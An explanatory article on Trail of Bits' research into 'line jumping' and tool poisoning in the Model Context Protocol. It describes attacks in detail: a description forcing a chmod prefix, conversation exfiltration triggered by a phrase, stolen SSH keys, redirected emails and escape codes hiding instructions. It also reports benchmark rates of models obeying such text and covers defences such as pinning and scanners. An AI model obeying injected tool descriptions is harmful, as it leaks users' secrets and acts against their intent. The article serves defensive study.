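# Trail of Bits' 2025 research on "line jumping" and malicious tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

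## What MCP is and what Trail of Bits reported

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A database company, for example, can build one MCP connector that works with every AI application that supports the standard.

In April 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published four blog posts on weaknesses in MCP and in the software that uses it, and in July it released a protective tool. *Model Context Protocol*, an overview page by Trail of Bits, describes the firm's business as ranging from vulnerability research to security consulting for companies. The firm's main finding was that a malicious server can give the model instructions through its tool descriptions, which reach the model before the user has approved any action.

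### One connection, step by step

The host application is the program the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains one or more MCP clients, and each client communicates with exactly one MCP server, the program that offers the tools. A server can run on a remote machine, but Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, noted in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) that servers are usually programs people install on their own computers.

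Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, illustrates the exchange with a weather service. In the version of 28 July 2026, the example runs roughly as follows.

1. The host application connects to the server and its client sends a request named `tools/list`.
2. The server returns its list. Here it holds one tool with the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a definition of the one parameter the tool needs, a location, which has a short description of its own.
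3. The host application puts the names, descriptions and parameter definitions into the model's context, meaning all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. Without this step the model would not know that the tool exists.
4. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model proposes a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.
5. The host application shows the proposed call to the user, who approves or refuses it.
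6. The client sends the call as a `tools/call` request. The server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, the host application adds it to the context, and the model writes its answer.

The sequence was the same in spring 2025, except that it began with a handshake in which client and server agreed on a protocol version and declared what each supported. The maintainers removed the handshake in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and every request now carries that information.

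The server writes the text that enters the context at step 3, before the user is asked for approval at step 5. The user is asked to approve the proposed call, and even one who studies that call closely may never have seen the tool description that led the model to propose it. Step 3 can also repeat, because a server may change its list of tools, and a client that learns of the change requests the list again.

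### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The text can be in a web page, an email, or a tool description.

The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the application's instructions and the server's descriptions as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. An application can mark where each piece came from, but those marks are also tokens in the sequence. Training makes a model give some sources more weight than others, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions from a less trusted source. In Willison's summary, models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

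Malicious instructions in tool descriptions can be hard to identify because even an honest description has to tell the model when and how to use the tool. The specification, for example, advises the developer of a shopping-basket tool to mention in the description that baskets expire after a period of inactivity, so that the model can take this into account. The same sentence telling the model to consult a certain tool first could be sensible advice from one server and the start of an attack from another.

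Willison thought the danger arises whenever a model that can use tools also receives untrusted text, not only in MCP, and that by April 2025 the problem had been known for more than two and a half years without a convincing remedy. Trail of Bits, by contrast, described an architectural flaw in MCP. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the models are susceptible to untrusted text and MCP gives third parties a standard way to put such text in the context as soon as the user connects a server. Changes to the protocol or the host application can limit how much of this text reaches the model, but they cannot make the model immune to the rest.

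### The two protections

*Jumping the line*, the first of Trail of Bits' four posts, argued that malicious tool descriptions defeat invocation controls and connection isolation, two protections that MCP is supposed to provide.

Invocation controls mean that a tool acts only when the model calls it and the user has consented. Trail of Bits took this to imply that a tool can do harm only through such a call. But a tool's description can alter the model's behaviour even if the tool is never used. Connection isolation means that servers cannot reach one another, so that one compromised server does limited damage. Trail of Bits objected that a malicious server does not need a channel to the others, because it can instruct the model, which has access to them all.

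Both protections have a basis in the specification, though Trail of Bits stated them more strongly than the text does. The version in force in spring 2025, dated 26 March 2025, states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." A host application that asks before every call complies with the wording of this rule, even if a description has already influenced what the model is about to propose. On isolation, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. That restricts what a server receives, but the same page makes the host application responsible for combining context from its various clients, so one model can receive descriptions from every connected server together.

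### What the specification requires, and of whom

The maintainers of MCP had anticipated untrustworthy servers. In the March 2025 specification, they tell developers of host applications and servers to treat "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted "unless obtained from a trusted server". They add that users should understand what a tool does before authorising its use.

In the specification, words such as MUST and SHOULD have their formal force only in capitals. The rule on consent and the general sentence on untrusted descriptions both use lower case, so they lack that force. The page on tools has a capitalised MUST, but it applies to annotations, which are a separate field from the description. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers explained that servers use annotations to declare, for instance, whether a tool only reads data or can also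 destroy it. A host application can distrust an annotation by asking for confirmation anyway. Distrusting a description is harder because the model needs the text to use the tool, and neither passage contains a method for doing it or a test for deciding which servers to trust.

The MCP specification recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. According to its page on tools, there SHOULD always be a person "in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", and applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use. Developers may depart from a SHOULD for good reason, though Willison urged them to read it as MUST. Trail of Bits listed Cursor, Cline and Windsurf among the coding tools that let users choose to run commands without approval.

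According to the specification, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so implementers SHOULD build consent and authorisation steps, put access controls in place and document the security implications. The protocol also doesn't prescribe a design for the approval dialog. Two host applications can both conform to MCP and differ greatly in how much of a tool's description they show the user. Users therefore can't infer much about an application's safety from its support for MCP.

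Little of this has changed since. Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, the main page of the November 2025 version, repeats the wording on consent, trust and enforcement, as does a draft from mid-July 2026, two weeks before the current version came out. The current page on tools keeps the MUST on annotations and the SHOULD on human approval, and the current *Architecture* (2026) keeps the principle that servers should not see into one another. The maintainers' long list of changes for July 2026 covers the removal of the handshake, new rules for caching lists of tools, and stricter checks when a client logs in to a service, but no new rule on the text of tool descriptions.

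In *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the trade publication SecurityWeek described the July 2026 version of the MCP specification as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Developers and operators were already responsible for consent and for trust in tool descriptions when Trail of Bits published its research in 2025.

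### The four posts and the tool

Trail of Bits published the series within ten days and followed it with the tool three months later:

- 21 April 2025: in *Jumping the line*, the firm reported that a server can steer a model through its tool descriptions before the model calls any of the server's tools. It gave this the name line jumping.
- 23 April 2025: Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* presents a tool description that makes the model send the entire conversation to the server once a chosen phrase, such as "thank you", occurs in it.
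- 29 April 2025: Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* demonstrates that control codes for text terminals can hide a server's words from the user while the model still receives them.
- 30 April 2025: Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* documents MCP software that keeps API keys, the secret strings with which a program identifies itself to an online service, in unencrypted files that other users of the same computer can often read.
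- 28 July 2025: Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* announced a test release of mcp-context-protector, a program that stands between the host application and a server and holds back new or altered descriptions until the user has approved them.

The posts of 21, 23 and 29 April all concern text that a server supplies. The credential problem is different, as Trail of Bits pointed out, and can harm a user even when no server is malicious. Even a careful check of a server's descriptions doesn't show where that server stores its keys.

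Invariant Labs, a company working on the security of AI agents, warned about malicious tool descriptions before Trail of Bits did. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, introduced the term tool poisoning for malicious instructions inside tool descriptions. It classed the attack as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions reach the model through material it processes and not from the user. Willison discussed the notice on 9 April, so the idea was public well before the Trail of Bits series began. *Jumping the line* briefly acknowledges that "other researchers" have called the attack tool poisoning, but does not name Invariant Labs.

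Tool poisoning and line jumping overlap. Tool poisoning covers any malicious instruction in a tool description, including one that takes effect only when the model uses that tool, whereas line jumping covers only effects that occur before the model uses it. Invariant Labs had already demonstrated such an effect too, with a description that changed how a model used a different server's tool. On a publications list, Trail of Bits describes line jumping as a vulnerability "we discovered in MCP", but the dates do not support a claim to have discovered the underlying attack. The firm's own contribution in its first post was the argument that consent at the moment of a tool call comes too late to protect the context.

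### Spread and governance

MCP was five months old when the posts appeared. By December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, described it as the de facto standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools, and included tool poisoning among the threats to it. That month, the protocol's maintainers counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code supported the protocol by then, as well as Claude and Cursor.

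Monthly downloads of the main kits were nearly half a billion by July 2026, according to the maintainers' release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). Download counts include automated installations, so they do not measure the number of users, but growth of about fivefold in under eight months is hard to explain without a large increase in use.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The founding contributions came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, listed eight founding members at the top tier, which costs $350,000: those three companies, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. David Soria Parra, a co-inventor of the protocol, is a lead maintainer, and Den Delimarsky became the second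 in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

The donation covered the protocol but not the host applications, which stayed with the companies that make them. A new rule on tool descriptions would have to come from the MCP maintainers. Each company still decides what its own host application shows a user before a server's text reaches the model, as Anthropic does for Claude Desktop and Claude Code.

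## Judging what a tool description can make a model do

### A prefix on every command

For its first post, Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reports on the user's workstation. Trail of Bits invented an operating system for the computer, Kpyndzkyff, and described it as almost identical to Linux except that every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) must begin with `chmod -R 0666 ~;`. On real Linux, this prefix changes the read, write and run permissions on the user's home directory and everything inside it. Trail of Bits gave each part of the prefix a harmless false meaning, such as "custom home module" for `chmod`. It also wrote that the model need not mention the prefix to the user, and falsely claimed that the tool was required by GDPR, the European data protection law, and SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that hold customer data.

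The description ends with sample questions. Some, about Python programming, are meant to make the model call the tool. Others, such as "How much hard drive space do I have?", appear below a request that the model apply the instructions "even WITHOUT calling this tool".

Suppose the user has also connected a trusted server that runs shell commands, and asks about disk space. The model puts the prefix in front of the usual command and proposes a call to the trusted server's tool. If the user approves, the trusted server runs both commands. Neither invocation controls nor connection isolation prevents this, because the user approved the call and the malicious server only supplied a description. A user who reads the proposed command and knows `chmod` could still stop it. Trail of Bits doubted that many would, because people tend to consult an AI assistant on matters at the edge of their expertise.

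Trail of Bits wrote that the command makes the home directory readable and writable for everyone on the computer, but mode 0666 would not quite do that. It gives the owner, the owner's group and everyone else permission to read and write, without permission to execute. Users need execute permission on a directory to enter it and reach the files inside, so other users could at most list the file names. The owner would be locked out too. When run from an ordinary Linux account, the command changes the home directory first and then typically fails with "permission denied" on everything in it. The user would probably notice quickly, because programs could no longer read their settings.

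An attacker could choose a different permission mode, but would still need some other access to the machine to read the files. The example is therefore good evidence that a model will follow a strange instruction from one server when it uses another server's tool, but it only weakly supports the claim that an attacker could steal files this way.

### A phrase that sends the conversation

The second post describes a more practical theft. Trail of Bits disguised its malicious tool as a spellchecker and compliance checker. The tool's description contains instructions for the model to call it once the words "thank you" appear, and to send it every message so far along with the output of other tools. The attacker may therefore also receive files, emails or database records that the model fetched through trusted servers.

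The server plants this instruction as soon as the user connects it, but the conversation leaves the host application only when the model calls the malicious tool. In that respect the attack is weaker than the shell prefix, which works without such a call. The user may be able to stop the theft if the host application asks for approval before every call and shows what the call contains, but not if automatic approval is on.

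Trail of Bits gave several reasons why an attacker might prefer this to running commands. An attacker would most likely spread a malicious server through a public registry or a backdoor in an existing project, which can be slow. The backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software common on Linux, took nearly two years to put in place. Getting caught once wastes all of that work, and unexpected commands are among the easiest things for a defender to notice. The commands may also run in an isolated container that holds nothing of value.

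Conversations often contain passwords, business plans or medical details, and a server that stays connected can collect them for months. The trigger for calling the tool can also be a pattern, such as a number formatted like a bank account number. The model then calls the tool rarely, and mostly when the conversation contains something worth stealing.

### Invariant Labs' experiments with Cursor

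Three weeks earlier, Invariant Labs had tried two attacks on the code editor Cursor. One used a tool for adding two numbers, with an extra text parameter named `sidenote`. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files and pass their contents in that parameter. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often includes their credentials, and the other was the user's private SSH key, which logs the user in to other computers. The model was also instructed to distract the user by explaining the mathematics of addition. Cursor's model read both files and sent their contents. The editor asked for confirmation, but even the expanded view of its dialog didn't show the key.

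In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected a trusted server that had an email tool and a malicious server that had another adding tool. The adding tool's description included a rule that the email tool must send every message to the attacker's address, supposedly to avoid a technical fault. Cursor's model followed the rule even when the user had named a different recipient, and it never called the adding tool. Invariant Labs called this shadowing, because one server's description changes how the model uses another server's tool.

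The redirected emails are an example of line jumping, though not described that way, and the shell prefix works the same way. The stolen SSH key is tool poisoning but not strictly line jumping, because the instruction applies when the model is about to use the malicious tool. This distinction matters when judging a host application, because a rule that blocks calls to unfamiliar servers would have protected the SSH key but not the emails.

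Trail of Bits extended the idea to harm that needs no tool call. A description could instruct the model to put subtle security flaws into the code it writes, or to leave certain warnings out when it reports on a company's systems. Because the model's output is ordinary text, the host application has no tool call to submit for approval. The firm described these cases as possibilities and published no test of them.

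### How often models comply

Neither post gives a success rate or a number of trials. The first mentions "client applications and models we tested" but names only Claude Desktop, and the second names no application. Invariant Labs published screenshots from one editor. This evidence shows that the attacks can work, but not how often they succeed.

In August 2025, Wang, Gao and colleagues published *MCPTox*, the first large measurement. They added poisoned descriptions to 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers in 1,348 test cases, and ran these on 20 model settings. They counted an attack as successful only if the model responded to an ordinary request by calling a legitimate tool in the harmful way the description asked for. No case required a call to the poisoned tool, so the benchmark fits line jumping closely. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's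 o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases.

The most effective method was to change a detail of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average. Wang and colleagues also found that a bare malicious command in a description has almost no effect. An effective one adds when to act and a plausible reason. Trail of Bits' shell prefix instruction does both, since it applies to every command and gives an invented operating system as the reason.

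More capable models were often easier to attack in that study. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to better instruction-following. If they were right, the problem should have grown as models improved.

Tool descriptions now have less influence over some developers' models. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through eleven frameworks (software libraries for building AI agents) and once directly through OpenAI's programming interface. Every run had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs overall, and in 27.2% of those for the 26 scenarios that the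 study classes as tool poisoning.

The rates for individual models matter more than the average:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

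Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did twice as badly as its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), citing the poisoned description, compared with 3% the year before. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

Shaikh and Montaruli looked for deliberate defences against poisoned descriptions in the frameworks' code and found none. They did not compare protected frameworks with unprotected ones, although the 22.9% is sometimes taken as the success rate "without framework defences". That rate also counts attacks that did not complete a theft. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address in 12.1% of the successes, or just under 3% of valid runs. This is a lower bound because many scenarios could not produce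 such proof, since the malicious server's own tools only recorded the call and sent nothing on. About half of all successes were calls to those tools, so those successes resemble the conversation theft more than the shell prefix.

Low rates can also mislead, because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model performed the same tasks without an attack. A model that seldom manages to call a tool would look safe by their measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% in their study and 70.9% in the study by Wang and colleagues, who counted the calls a model wrote whether or not software carried them out.

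The stronger models look more vulnerable in a different test. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often a model calls a malicious tool in WebMCP, a related standard for browser tools. Among five attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions, success rates ranged from 0% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0% to 78% for GPT-5.4. Calling a malicious tool is a less serious failure than revealing a secret, which may explain part of the gap between the tests.

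Shaikh and Montaruli used fixed texts based on published techniques, which the models' developers may have trained against. Real attackers can adapt their texts. In *A2M*, Gao (2026) repeatedly adjusted a tool's description and other metadata to get the model GLM-4.6 to call it, and the model then called the malicious tool in 93.6% of cases on average. The same texts worked in 63.6% of cases on four other models. Attackers can also test a text beforehand. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the individual results were the same, so a text that works once on a given model and framework will probably work again.

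Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, thought the host application matters more than the model. They tried four poisoning attacks on seven applications and got different outcomes, although six of the seven ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five did not check descriptions for malicious content. But because the model barely varied, the test cannot show how much changing it would help. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both, and found nine of their twelve configurations within three percentage points of one another. However, their frameworks lacked the checks and approval dialogs that differ between finished products. A buyer has reason to ask about both the model and the application, and an application that hides what it sends is still a problem when the model's rate is low.

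### Attacks outside the laboratory

Documented attacks through tool descriptions are much rarer than experiments. The clearest case is a server named productivity-suite, which Fogel (2026) described in *Deadbugz*, an August 2026 report for the firm Pillar Security. The server's two tools, which format and summarise text, work normally at first. After a client has made three tool calls, the server changes its tool descriptions to include instructions to search the user's machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and to hide this from the user.

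On 10 August, a single GitHub account tried to spread the server by opening 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's software projects) within 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed them, maintainers had closed 19 and left four open. They had merged none through GitHub's usual function, and Fogel named no victims.

Deadbugz is close to line jumping, because its malicious instructions can act through other tools once they appear. It isn't line jumping in the strict sense, because the user's model must call the server three times before the malicious text appears. It also uses a rug pull, changing its tool descriptions after approval, so a reviewer who read only the originals would have found nothing wrong.

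The better-known postmark-mcp attack, from September 2025, worked through a package's code rather than a tool description. Someone unconnected with Postmark, an email service, published the package for sending email through it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. The security firm Koi found that version 1.0.16 contained one new line of code, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also dates the change to that version. The model used the email tool as the user wished, so even a model immune to prompt injection would not have prevented the theft. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day rests on guesses about how many copies were in use and how many emails each user sent.

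Scans of public servers do not show conclusively how common poisoned descriptions are. *Exposed by Design*, a July 2026 audit, lists tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 servers, and Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found signs of it in 5.5% of 1,899. Such a finding means that a server's text or behaviour matched a test for poisoning, which does not establish that anyone intended an attack. So far, the evidence that models can be misled is much stronger than the evidence that attackers have profited from it.

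### The comparison with malicious software

Many programmers were unimpressed by these findings. In *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, an April 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that an MCP server already runs with the user's permissions. It doesn't need to trick a model into reading SSH keys, because "it can just....read the keys!" On this view, tool poisoning crosses no security boundary, because anyone who installs a malicious server has installed malicious software, and the same complaint applies to npm packages and code editor extensions.

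The objection is strong. A malicious server on the user's computer could run `chmod` itself, without inventing an operating system or risking the model's refusal. It could also directly read the files that Invariant Labs extracted through `sidenote`. The postmark-mcp developer took this direct route. Some companies have adopted the same position. Microsoft rejected a report from Shaikh and Montaruli about its AutoGen framework because "the attacker must already control the MCP server", which AutoGen's documentation treats as trusted. The German company deepset replied that users of its Haystack framework should vet an outside server as they would any other outside service.

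The argument fails for remote servers, which run no code on the user's machine and can obtain only what the host application sends them. Someone who connects a remote weather service expects it to learn which city they asked about. If its description can make the model read a private key and include it in the request, the service has gained access that the user never gave it. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread called this a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. The Deadbugz account apparently saw this advantage, since 17 of its 23 pull requests pointed to a remote server and only four to a local file. The argument also fails for a local server that the user has confined to a container without access to personal files.

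Attackers can also use tool descriptions to exploit the access that other connected servers have. A confined or remote malicious server cannot log in to the user's email account, but its description can get the model to send messages through a trusted server that has access. Inspecting the trusted server's code would not reveal the attack, because that server behaves correctly. Someone who helped write the Invariant Labs notice made this point in the thread, adding that package managers can vet local servers and that remote ones are harder to verify.

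A poisoned description adds little to what an ordinary local server's code can already do with the user's full permissions. Reading the description doesn't replace checking who published the program and what its code does. With a remote server, the user usually can't inspect the code, so the descriptions are among the few things left to review.

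## Reviewing a server's text and keeping it from changing

A reviewer needs to see the same text as the model, but a terminal can hide some of it. An ANSI escape code is a character sequence that makes the terminal change colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. The terminal carries out the code without displaying it. The model receives the code as ordinary characters, along with any text the code hides from the user.

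### Text that a terminal hides

In April 2025 Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, and found that it did not filter escape codes from tool descriptions or tool outputs. The firm did not test any other programs but thought similar assistants could have the same weakness.

Its worked example is a tool that supposedly reports on the user's network. The tool's description includes an instruction to consult it before answering any question about programming or IT. The tool then returns a few sentences about the user's Linux, Windows and Mac computers. According to the sentence on Windows, Python packages must come from a particular server, which the attacker controls. The code `ESC[38;5;231;49m` precedes that sentence. `38;5;231` sets the text colour to white, `49` sets the background to the terminal's default, and `m` marks the sequence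 as a formatting command. The sentence is invisible on a white background, but in the test the model still read it and recommended the attacker's server.

Trail of Bits presented escape codes as a way to hide line jumping, but this example hides text in a tool's output, which reaches the model only after a tool call. The tool description that prompts the call stays readable. White text is also legible on the dark backgrounds many programmers use.

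Moving the cursor hides text on any background. Another sample begins with an instruction to send the user's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) to an outside address. Two codes then move the cursor back to the start of the instruction, and a false report of a clean security scan overwrites it. The false report has to cover the whole instruction, but the version printed in the post is slightly too short and would leave the word "command" at the end of its first line.

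To hide longer text, an attacker can use escape codes that move the cursor to the top left corner of the screen and clear everything below it. Trail of Bits used this to hide detailed instructions for building a backdoor into the user's software, then displayed a harmless list of the user's servers. Escape codes can also create links whose address differs from the visible text. A link that appears to lead to a familiar login page can open the attacker's copy, regardless of how the model behaves.

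According to Trail of Bits, the simplest fix is to replace every escape character (hexadecimal byte 1b), which begins all of these sequences. If the program substitutes a visible placeholder, the terminal prints the rest of the code as text, and the reviewer can see that someone tried to hide something. This doesn't help against invisible Unicode characters, which hide text without an escape code.

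### Whether current programs filter the codes

Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026) lists several related protections. Since 18 August 2026, permission dialogs have omitted the "don't ask again" option when they cannot display the full request. Since 26 August, links in formatted text whose address contains a control character have appeared as plain text. In October, Anthropic stopped a built-in GitHub command from sending control characters to the terminal.

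None of the additions and changes listed in the changelog between May and November 2026 concerns escape codes in MCP descriptions or outputs, but Anthropic may have dealt with those in an earlier version or in a bug fix. Users can check by connecting a test server with a harmless colour code in its tool description and output. If the text appears in colour, the program isn't filtering out the code.

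Other programs have had similar weaknesses. OSV's *OpenClaw has ACP CLI approval prompt ANSI escape sequence injection* reports that tool titles in the AI agent OpenClaw could carry escape codes into approval prompts and permission logs. The codes are particularly harmful in an approval prompt because the user relies on it to make a decision. OSV gives 2026.3.25 as the first patched version, while GitLab's advisory of the same title (2026) gives 2026.3.28, so the later one is the safer choice. VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* describes a similar flaw in an add-on for Claude Code, where the codes came from folder names and branch addresses, not from MCP. Developers have to filter text everywhere a program prints it, and these flaws suggest that they sometimes miss a place.

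### Approving descriptions and pinning them

Even a reviewer who sees all of a server's text can check only the current version, and the server can change it after approval, as in productivity-suite's rug pull. The usual countermeasure is trust-on-first-use pinning, in which software saves the descriptions when the user first approves them and blocks any later change until the user approves that too.

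Trail of Bits built this into mcp-context-protector, which it released as a test version in July 2025. The program is a wrapper that looks like an MCP server to the host application and passes messages between the application and the real server, so neither side needs to be modified.

1. The user sets up the host application to connect to the wrapper instead of the server. At first the wrapper blocks everything. The model can't call the server's tools and doesn't receive their descriptions.
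2. In a separate command-line program, the user reads the tool descriptions, the parameter descriptions and the server instructions, a general text about how to use the server. The program shows each escape character as the letters ESC.
3. If the user approves, the wrapper saves this text in a local database and makes the tools available.
4. If the server later adds a tool, or changes a tool's description or parameters, the wrapper blocks that tool and leaves the others available. If the server instructions change, it blocks the whole server.
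5. The user can also have a guardrail, software that looks for prompt injection, check every tool response. The wrapper quarantines a suspicious response and sends the host application an error message. The user can then inspect the response and release it.

The fourth step would have kept productivity-suite's new descriptions from reaching the model without approval, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, where the malicious change was in the code.

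Pinning also can't cover tool outputs, because they differ from call to call. A server with harmless descriptions can still return malicious instructions, as in the white-text example, and then the only defenses are the optional guardrail and escape-code filter. Trail of Bits gave no detection rates for the guardrail when it announced the tool.

Pinning also doesn't protect a user who approves a malicious first version without noticing, because the wrapper will keep treating that version as trusted.

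Trail of Bits itself warned of alert fatigue. Some vendors change their tools often, and users who have to approve every change may stop reading carefully or turn the protection off. For these vendors' servers, it recommended that an organisation's security engineers review the changes centrally. Claude Code now supports part of this. In September 2026, Anthropic added a setting that lets an organisation provide remote MCP servers to all its users, and other settings restrict which servers users may add themselves. None of these settings pins the tool descriptions.

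The wrapper also doesn't have access to the whole conversation, so it can't check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for. AlignmentCheck, a component of Meta's LlamaFirewall, does check this, but it needs the full message history. Trail of Bits had already shown that a server can obtain the history by tricking the model. It chose not to use that trick in the wrapper because it thought one security control should not deliberately break another.

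### Scanners and signed definitions

Three months earlier, Invariant Labs released a scanner that finds the MCP servers in a user's configuration files, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). It looks for hidden instructions and for descriptions that refer to another server's tools. It also stores a hash of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does, so that a later scan can detect a rug pull.

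The scanner is easier to adopt than the wrapper because it takes only one command. But it finds a change only when someone runs it again, and by then the model may have read the new text. Productivity-suite, for example, would probably have passed a first scan. Trail of Bits made a similar objection to scanning without a proxy, but acknowledged that mcp-scan also had a proxy mode that checked messages as they passed, though the user had to start it as a separate process.

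The scan also raises a privacy concern. Invariant Labs checked descriptions partly on its own servers and collected them for research, including how they changed over time. It did not log the contents of tool calls. Sharing descriptions hardly matters for a public server, but a company's internal tool descriptions can reveal a lot about its systems.

The Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposal from an independent team, would change MCP itself. Trail of Bits explained that it uses signatures based on OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, to show that a tool definition is authentic and unaltered. This requires developers of servers and host applications to change how they work, and somebody to manage the signing keys. Trail of Bits thought ETDI could be a robust solution if the whole ecosystem adopted it, and offered its wrapper for use in the meantime.

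A signature would prevent an outsider from altering a description on its way to the user, but a developer could sign a malicious one. Someone would still have to read the text and decide whether to trust the developer.

### Microsoft's warning to companies

On 30 June 2026 Microsoft published a scenario in which nobody reads the changed text. A finance team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making custom assistants, to build an agent that answers questions about supplier invoices. The agent can use the company's list of approved suppliers, Outlook, and an outside MCP server that checks bank details. The team approves the outside server without a separate security review.

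Later, a developer of that server changes a tool description but leaves the tool's name and user-facing summary unchanged. The new description contains instructions to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the request, supposedly to detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary along with the bank details. The server returns a plausible answer and keeps the invoice data.

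The agent reads records the analyst is allowed to read and contacts a server the team approved, so the default settings may raise no alert. Pinning would interrupt the attack when the tool description changed. An approval dialog would help only if it showed the extra data and the analyst noticed it.

Microsoft said the technique was "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it did not name any affected organisation, give the number of cases or say whether any attacks succeeded. It also recommended its own security products throughout. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than Pillar Security's report on productivity-suite, which identified an actual server.

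Microsoft usefully advised companies to treat tool descriptions as system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, and to review changes to them just as strictly. It also suggested looking for commands in text that should only document a tool. That check will produce false alarms because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions.

All of this leaves the work to the customer, as Microsoft's reply about AutoGen did.

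### Hints and enforceable limits

In their March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol, the MCP maintainers call all annotations a server writes about its tools hints, since a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. When the idea of annotations first came up, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked how a client could use information it knew it couldn't trust.

The maintainers answer that hints can improve warnings and confirmation dialogs, but that developers should rely on "deterministic controls" for safety guarantees. These controls apply a fixed rule whatever the model has read. Someone who needs to be sure that a tool can't send data out should restrict its network access or run it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer.

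The post discusses annotations, but its reasoning also applies to descriptions. A network block works even if a reviewer misses a malicious sentence and the model follows it. In Microsoft's scenario, a complete block would make the bank check impossible, but a rule allowing only a supplier's name and account number in the request would have stopped the invoices from being sent. Microsoft also recommended such controls, including rules that inspect what an agent sends to a tool.

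Model Context Protocol also points out that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. It uses Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The finance agent has all three. In March 2026 the maintainers had five proposals to consider for new annotations or related features, one written by GitHub and OpenAI. With suitable labels, a host application could require approval for outgoing calls once the model has read untrusted text. The host would still have to decide whose labels to believe, and the maintainers noted that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust.

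### Changes in Claude Code

The Trail of Bits post on escape codes quotes no reply from Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic told another security firm, OX Security, that a different flaw the firm had reported was "expected behavior". In that flaw, the configuration of local servers can be used to run commands. The changes to Claude Code give a better idea of how a user's exposure has changed since the 2025 test.

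According to Anthropic, interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode since 28 September 2026 unless the user or organisation has set another mode. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate check by a model) approves or blocks many actions that Claude Code would otherwise have submitted to the user, so a person is less likely to see a malicious call. Anyone who relies on approving each call personally has to change the setting.

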